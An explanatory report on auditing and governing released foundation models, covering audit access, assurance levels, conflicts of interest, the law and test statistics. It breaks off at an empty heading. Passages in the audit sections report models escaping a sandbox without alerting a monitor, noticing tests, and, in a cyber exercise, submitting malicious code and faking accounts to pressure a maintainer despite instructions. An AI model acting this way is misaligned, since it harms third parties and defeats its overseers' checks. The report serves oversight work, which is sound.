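# Audits, Limitation Statements, Use-Restricting Licences and Vulnerability Disclosure for Released Foundation Models

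## What developers can and cannot control after releasing a model

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on very broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots and many image generators are foundation models. After the release, companies build products on the model and the public uses them, sometimes with harmful results. For example, a medical assistant may give a wrong dose, or someone may make a fake nude image of a former partner.

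Developers who release a model have four common ways to reduce the harm it may cause. They can arrange an independent audit, in which outsiders examine the model against stated criteria. They can publish a limitation statement, a frank account of where the model fails and what nobody tested. They can include use restrictions in the licence, which forbid particular uses. They can also accept reports of flaws and fix them, usually through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately before telling the public. How much these measures can achieve depends heavily on whether the developer gives anyone else the model's weights at release.

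### Weights and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what output it produces from a given input. The developer sets them through training, which means running examples through the model and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Large language models are trained on trillions of tokens, the small units into which software divides text, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Training is the expensive part. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Meta's Llama 2 models at 3.3 million hours of processor time, or around $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024. Training produces a set of files, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough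 computer can run the model without the developer's help.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model's weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical texts or writing in a language that the original data neglected. It takes far less money and skill than training from scratch. Some other modifications need no new data. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines several models into one. None of these changes is harmful in itself, but fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards (its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests), sometimes by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ordinary fine-tuning data weakened the safeguards.

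### Who stands between the developer and the harm

Many people harmed by a foundation model never dealt with its developer. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) mapped the parties between the two for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups.

Meta trains Llama, a family of open models. A hosting site such as Hugging Face stores the weights and lets people find and download them. A downstream developer then adapts them, as Meditron's developers did when they fine-tuned Llama for medicine. Suppose another downstream developer, a software company, builds a symptom checker on Meditron, and a clinic offers it to patients. The clinic is the deployer and the patients are the users. If the checker misses a heart attack, the fault may lie in Meta's training data,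 the fine-tuning, the way the software company set up the checker, or the clinic's decision to use such a tool for emergencies at all.

These parties control different safeguards. For fake intimate images, Srikumar and colleagues note that the original developer can screen sexual material out of the training data, whoever adapts the model can add filters, and the hosting site can take down versions tuned to produce such images. App makers can detect the images and let users report them, and social networks can limit their spread. When one company trains, hosts and sells a closed system, it controls most of these safeguards itself. With an open model, different parties control them, and each may assume that another has dealt with the problem.

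Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found no settled norm for dividing responsibility between the developer of an open model and its users. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, propose one: an organisation should take on the risk management tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or substantially more of both than others in the chain from developer to user. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to open models, because the developer knows most about the model but cannot easily see how it is used, while the deployer has the opposite problem.

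### What stays possible after release

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or another provider controls. Users send requests through a website or an API (an interface through which one program calls another), and the weights stay on those computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", although most come without the training data or training code.

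Open weights can run on the user's own machine, on rented general-purpose cloud computers, or on a platform that specialises in serving models, such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. Kapoor and colleagues observe that, by default, the developer cannot see how the model is being used in any of these places. A specialised platform knows which models it is serving, however, so the developer can try to reach an agreement with it.

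| What the developer may want to do | Model hosted by its developer | Open weights on a specialised platform | Open weights on a user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch how people use it | Yes | Only with the platform's cooperation | No |
| Change the model | Yes, for everyone at once | If the platform installs the new version | If the user installs the new version |
| Withdraw access | Yes, for one account or for all | If the platform agrees to stop serving it | No |
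| Recall copies | Users hold none | No | No |

OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted groups with links to foreign states who were using ChatGPT for cyber operations, which it could do partly because it ran the model itself. Mistral, a French developer, cannot do the same for downloaded copies of its Mixtral 8x7B, whose weights it released in 2023 over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that leaves no single party in control of distribution. Limiting who may download a model also offers limited protection. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model that same year, but the weights leaked.

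Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that hosts a model can still release the weights later. Some developers therefore release in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI. Staging gives a developer time to find faults while it can still correct them for everybody, since after the weights are out, a fix reaches only the copies whose owners install it.

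Developers don't fully control how people use hosted models either. Users get round safeguards by prompting (jailbreaking) or through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. Developers who can monitor requests still have to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, and a request to find security holes in a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

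Some control over open weights is sometimes possible after release. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so they can run in fewer places, and NTIA expected legal tools such as takedown requests to depend partly on this limit. Open release also makes outside testing easier, because outsiders can test downloaded weights without asking permission, whereas the developer of a hosted model decides how much of its internals anyone may examine.

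### How the four practices are supposed to reduce harm

Each practice works, if it works, through a chain of events.

- An audit reduces harm when the auditor finds a fault and someone with the power to fix it does so.
- A limitation statement reduces harm when a downstream developer or deployer reads that the model is unreliable at some task, and keeps it away from that task.
- A use restriction reduces harm by deterring people, or by giving the developer grounds to close an account, demand a takedown or sue.
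- A report of a flaw reduces harm when it reaches somebody who can repair the flaw, and the repair then reaches the systems that people are using.

Control over a released model can fail at any step, and the weakest steps tend to differ between hosted and open-weight models. An auditor might find the same fault in both, but the host can correct it for all users, while the publisher of open weights has to persuade strangers to update. A host can also enforce its terms of use by threatening to close a user's account, whereas a developer enforcing the licence on a downloaded copy must find and identify the violator before suing.

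How much a developer can prevent also depends on the kind of harm. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish reckless use, by people who are misguided or uninformed, from deliberate misuse. A candid limitation statement may well prevent reckless use, but it seems unlikely to stop a fraudster.

### Three grades of evidence

Much of the evidence people offer for these practices covers only the early steps between adopting a practice and its effects, so it helps to sort the evidence by the last step it covers.

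The weakest grade of evidence shows only that somebody carried out the practice, such as an auditor delivering a report or a developer publishing a model card, the document that accompanies a model and usually contains its limitation statement. The next grade shows that the practice changed what somebody did, such as a developer retraining the model or a clinic choosing another tool. The strongest grade, outcome evidence, shows that harm decreased, for example because fewer patients got bad advice or fewer fake images circulated.

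The gap between changed conduct and reduced harm is wider than it looks. OpenAI's intervention presumably changed what those state-linked groups could do with ChatGPT. Whether fewer break-ins followed is another matter, because the groups could have moved to a different tool. (They had been using a closed model although open ones were available, as NTIA remarked, so people do not always go where the oversight is thinnest.)

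Evidence about outcomes is hardest to get for open-weight models, because someone has to count the harm and trace it to a model. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that companies regularly publish figures on misuse, but concede that this may not be feasible for models that people run on their own devices.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm the release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. This differs from the total harm people do with the model, because some of those who misuse it would have managed with a search engine, an older program or a rival's model.

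Kapoor and colleagues assess the risk that open models add in six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, the size of the risk without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had raised the risk, though their findings may still be correct.

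Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open foundation models to be considerable for fake intimate images but low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Criminals made fake intimate images long before open foundation models existed, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. They thought open models still added to the risk because people could now fine-tune one to depict a specific person, others with no skill could then use the result, and the software ran on a laptop or phone. For vulnerability discovery, attackers already had good free tools, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones.

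The judgment on vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and rested on an explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved greatly since then, so anyone relying on that judgment now should first redo the analysis.

NTIA used a stricter definition for policy purposes, counting a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. The last condition makes sense for a government deciding what to restrict, since it cannot recall weights already released. But it also means that every release raises the baseline for the next. If each of ten successive releases increases some risk by 5 per cent over its predecessor, each increase looks tolerable, but together they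 raise the risk by 63 per cent. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend for this reason, and NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

A released model's marginal risk limits how much harm the four practices can prevent. If scammers can easily switch to an equally good model, even a use restriction that every scammer obeyed would barely change the number of scams. The availability of other models matters less for accidents. A clinic that heeds a warning and keeps an unreliable model out of its emergency room has avoided a harm, unless it adopts an equally unreliable alternative.

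### Where the combination came from

The idea of using these practices together on open models developed in 2023 and 2024, during a debate about whether developers should release weights at all. The Partnership on AI published its first deployment guidance in October 2023. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) records that the guidance recommended against open release of the most capable models. President Biden also signed the executive order that led to the NTIA report that October, and NTIA's call for comments in early 2024 drew 332 responses. In April 2024, the Partnership and GitHub, the code-hosting company, held a workshop on alternatives to withholding open models. Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* reports that an NTIA policy specialist gave the opening remarks.

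The workshop produced a list of fifteen measures to prevent, detect and respond to harm. They included outside evaluation, documentation for downstream developers, licences that prohibit harmful uses, and channels for reporting incidents. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged that licences are hard to enforce, that outside evaluation needs a supply of skilled evaluators, and that a reporting channel depends on people knowing about it and being willing to use it.

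NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It advised the government to gather better evidence, partly by encouraging audits and disclosures and, where appropriate, requiring them. That November, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) spread responsibilities for open releases across the companies that train models, those that adapt them and others in the chain, a considerable change from the advice of a year earlier.

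A table by Srikumar and colleagues matches each measure to the parties who should carry it out. It is labelled "initial workshop consensus" and has question marks against the pairings that still needed exploring. Agreement on the list was not based on measurements of what the measures achieve.

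## Commissioning an independent audit

Before testing begins, the developer and auditor agree on what the auditor will examine, which criteria to apply, how much access the auditor will have, and how much of the result will be public. These terms determine much of what the audit can establish. The agreement should also specify who must act if the result is bad.

### One model or the whole company

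The narrowest audit covers a single model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that, since GPT-4, the company has given outside teams early versions of its models before release to test a particular capability with their own methods. For GPT-5, the capabilities tested included deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

Testing a model on its own can overstate or understate the risk of the system people use. A hosted model usually runs behind filters and monitors that catch some of its bad outputs, so the product may be safer than the model. An agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks, may be more capable than the model alone. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives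 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). When a model's weights are open, some users will remove the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. It is therefore most useful to test the weights after a serious attempt to remove their safeguards.

Some risks arise before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, adds that a company may use a model internally long before selling it. The danger during that period depends partly on whether the company monitors every internal use and on how its staff respond to warnings, and testing the model alone cannot determine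 either.

For such reasons, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should examine whole companies. These audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI, and would look at computing hardware and governance as well as software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, has tried something similar on one type of risk. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

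A company-wide audit takes longer and exposes more confidential information. It makes most sense for developers that use powerful unreleased models internally. A small firm that fine-tunes another developer's open model would probably learn more from a thorough test of its own product.

### Criteria

Financial auditors check a company's books against standards that the company didn't write, but AI has few such standards. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own safety policy, regulations and industry best practice. The safety policy is often the most specific of these, but the developer wrote it and can change it.

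An audit that checks a company against its own policy can still produce findings unfavourable to the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an early-warning threshold for the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

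Ajeya Cotra thinks the science of auditing is less advanced than discussion of it implies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could verify or refute. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to game the benchmark. METR says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it never intended to claim it had audited anything. Much of the outside scrutiny that developers arranged in 2026 is closer to expert investigation than to an accountant's audit, so readers should not treat a published report as a certificate of compliance.

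Developers also use outside assessors for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three: confirming a developer's claims, adding independent methods and supplementing the developer's expertise. Supplementing expertise is a good reason to hire a specialist, but someone who does part of the developer's work cannot easily judge it as well. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected, which a contract limited to the developer's preferred tests would prevent.

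### What each grade of access supports

With the lowest grade of access, the auditor can only send the model queries and read its outputs. Stephen Casper and colleagues set out the limits of this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who finds a harmful output has shown that the model can produce it. An auditor who finds none has shown much less, because the possible inputs are far too many to try and outputs reveal little about their causes. (How much a given number of clean results can show is a statistical question, which the section on audit tests takes up.)

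An auditor with access to the model's weights and activations (the internal values the model computes while processing an input) can run much stronger tests. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can show whether the model still has a dangerous ability that it was trained to refuse to use. The activations may contain information that the model's answer omits. Together, these tests can provide considerable evidence of what a determined person could make the model do.

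Access to documents and staff lets an auditor draw conclusions about the company. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see training details, data and the results of internal tests. An auditor who can also interview staff and read internal records can judge whether the company follows its own procedures and whether it left awkward results out of its public account.

Three things have changed since 2024. First, models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, which Apollo gives as one reason why tests of the finished model are insufficient. Good behaviour in response to queries is weaker evidence if the model may be behaving well because it has detected a test. Second, auditors have gained access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This gives them more than outputs alone but less than access to the weights. METR received it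 from all four companies in its 2026 pilot. Third, some evaluators now see checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, which can help them find out when an unwanted behaviour began.

Even with extensive access, an auditor's estimates may remain very uncertain. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing data, computing use and internal performance figures for released and unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

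Auditors need no permission to examine open weights, and the developer can't later revoke their access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR has assessed the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement. Outsiders can also repeat one another's work, which Solaiman noted may require the weights. But the weights come without training records, internal test results or staff to interview, so an open-weight developer that wants an audit of its practices has to give auditors access to these, just as a closed developer does.

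### Four assurance levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

AAL-1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited period. The auditors rely heavily on information from the company, so their conclusions mainly concern that system's properties and assume the company told the truth. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the baseline for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

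At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. They can therefore draw conclusions with some confidence about the behaviour of both the developer and its model. The proposal sets AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

At AAL-3, auditors take even fewer of the company's assertions for granted and examine more of its systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything that matters. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they recommend research and early pilots.

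The levels are useful mainly because they make it harder to pass off a brief test as a full examination. However, some of the contributors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain work and influence if auditing spreads.

An audit's conclusions also expire. A hosted system can change within days of the audit, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. For open weights, a finding stays true of the file that the auditor tested, because that file never changes, but it may be false of every fine-tuned version that people use.

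By these descriptions, METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic look closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But an assurance level describes how much the auditors can know, not how much the public can check, which depends on the terms of publication.

### Who controls the report

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

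METR's review of the section on automated research and a longer companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), both drew on extensive internal data. METR could freely publish its main conclusions in the companion study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said that rival developers could have used the confidential details to move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

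The comparison is imperfect because the subjects differed, but it suggests that the deeper an auditor goes, the more evidence the company will want to withhold from readers. Readers then have to trust the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement if the auditor is independent, but readers still can't check the reasoning themselves.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the internals of models. The terms of these arrangements vary a good deal.

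| Arrangement | Access | Redaction and delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff on site, with internal tools and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; redaction within preset categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls into them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and may request a delay |
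| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI sees the report first, may request redactions and a delay, and bars results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | OpenAI may redact confidential material and request a delay |
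| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training | As for METR at OpenAI; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The paper describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

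EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo said this might leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. If Apollo had not had the right to say so publicly, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

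Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but argued that they fell short of a pledge by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman to match the employee-level access that Anthropic had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports this criticism, stating that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

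Because audit terms differ so much, a report means little unless readers know the conditions behind it. For this purpose, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. It has also promised to publish what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Because AEF-1 concerns working conditions, evaluators could fully meet it and still run poor tests.

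In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. By Anthropic's account, the Accord commits companies to work with external "auditors or evaluators", which could mean anything from a brief test to a resident team. Rights of access, redaction and delay will therefore depend largely on what each company negotiates. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what those standards require.

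### Paying the auditor

If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor known for harsh reports may lose business to a more lenient one. This pressure can bias an audit without any dishonesty, if the auditor gives the client the benefit of the doubt on close calls. There will be many of these because the criteria for auditing AI are unsettled.

The simplest remedy is for auditors to refuse payment from the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is also taking no fee for its pilot, for which OpenAI covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Donors then have to cover the remaining costs. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient for the number of assessments needed.

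The same article proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. This would stop any one company from rewarding a friendly auditor. The companies would still control the money collectively, though, and the Forum is their own association, so the fund would need trustees they could not dismiss. Governments could also pay. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments might support embedded evaluators, including with funding. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on the companies but could expose them to political pressure, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both influences.

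They also suggest rules for when the developer does pay. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait. A separate body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as happens in accounting. The waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of auditors, because many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model have worked, or will want to work, for a company that trains one.

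An auditor can also have non-financial ties to developers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because the rules for accountants would probably force it to recuse itself, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants.

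Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which only partly address the criticism. METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, and its view on the early-warning threshold suggests that it is willing to. The point about revocation still stands, because METR stays only as long as Anthropic lets it. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

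Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an assessor still has a conflict of interest if the company it assesses might one day buy it, and no rule about audit fees would cover that.

### What the law requires

European and American law mostly do not require developers to hire an auditor. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing, but lets them do this themselves. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or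 they search properly and find no suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways.

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models carry systemic risk. The code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, which they can do by, for example, publishing the weights.

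California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that it used none. The duties depend on training compute and company revenue, so releasing a model's weights does not exempt its developer, although many smaller open-weight developers fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with amendments modelled on California's law, also relies on disclosure. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

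### After a bad finding

Because the law requires so little, the contract largely determines what happens when an auditor finds a serious problem. It can specify who receives the full report, how long the developer has to respond, whether the developer must delay the release, and whether the auditor tests the fix. These terms are much easier to agree on before anyone knows the result or has announced a launch date.

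Someone with authority over the developer's managers should see the unredacted findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend sending them to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. They would also let the company correct factual errors, but not influence the conclusions. Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redaction. The committee's access is especially important because Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model and may not publish results about it, so the public may not learn if that model behaves badly.

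A developer releasing open weights needs the audit to finish before the release, and an agreement that a serious finding will postpone publication, because a later repair won't reach every copy. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 left time for such an audit.

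## Turning audit tests into findings

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to write phishing messages. An auditor can't test that claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify what counts as a phishing message, what counts as a refusal, or how often the model may comply before the claim is false. The auditor has to settle these questions before testing, because lenient criteria chosen afterwards would let almost any model pass.

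### Defining the failure and choosing the cases

The auditor first defines failure precisely enough that two people reading the same answer would usually agree on whether it failed. The definition has to cover answers that decline a request and then offer a "training example" that a criminal could send unchanged. It should also specify the model version, the filters around it, and how many attempts a user gets.

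The auditor can draw test cases at random from real requests or construct them. A random sample shows how often the model fails in ordinary use. Constructed cases can expose failures that ordinary users rarely trigger, but the share that fail depends on how inventive the auditor was, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The developer of a hosted model can supply samples from its logs if its privacy terms allow it. An open-weight developer usually has no such logs, so the auditor has to construct cases or find a company that serves the model and will share samples from its logs.

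The scoring rule, including which runs count, also needs to be set in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach) without alerting a monitor. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Over all runs, the success rate was about 16%. The 45% figure is the right one for judging the monitor, and the 16% figure is the right one for judging how often this model would escape if asked.

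### Containing the test

Tests of dangerous abilities can do damage themselves. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm, but concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

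AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests, and could resume most of them by October. It had allowed internet access to give the models the tools a real attacker would have. Cutting that access makes a test safer but less realistic, which matters more now that models often notice when a situation is artificial. For open-weight models, containment depends entirely on whoever runs the test, since the developer may not know about it.

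### What a clean result shows

Suppose the auditor sends the model 300 phishing requests, drawn independently and at random, and it refuses them all. The failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails on a share *p* of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

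If a model shows no failures in 300 test requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because at any higher rate a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of clean trials, gives the same result (3/300). A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million such requests.

| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible per million requests |
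|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three failures raise it to about 2.6%. Estimates from small samples are much less certain in both directions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation, with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added to the model's summary of its earlier work. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 30%. This shows that the instruction was unreliable, but gives only a rough estimate of its failure rate.

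### When the bound does not hold

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose an auditor writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, giving 300 trials. If the model responds the same way to all ten versions of a request, the auditor has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of requests the auditor sampled. If the sample came from English-speaking office workers, it gives no bound for requests in Swahili. Even a good sample of last month's traffic may become unrepresentative once someone publishes a new way to bypass the safeguards.

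A bound on the average failure rate gives little assurance against deliberate misuse, because an adversary doesn't choose requests at random. Suppose a model fails on every request written in some obscure format, and one in a thousand of the requests the auditor draws from uses that format. A random test of 300 requests will miss the format 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), but an attacker who learns of it will succeed every time. Auditors who care about misuse therefore have to search for the worst requests they can find. If none of these makes the model fail, they can report how hard they searched, but not a failure rate for attackers.

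### Checking the scorer

People can read 300 answers, but to score 30,000, auditors often use another language model, and its mistakes affect the measured failure rate. Suppose the scorer catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. It would then flag about 2% of answers even if the audited model never failed. If it flags 5% of all answers, the true failure rate *p* satisfies 0.8*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.05, which gives 3.8%.

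To estimate these error rates, the auditor has people score a random sample of the answers without seeing the scorer's verdicts. The sample must include answers that the scorer passed, or it will reveal false alarms but not missed failures. If the scorer flags nothing in 300 trials and people find no failures in a random 100 of the answers, the human review alone supports an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. The tighter bound of 1% holds only if the scorer missed nothing in the other 200.

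### Stopping when the result looks good

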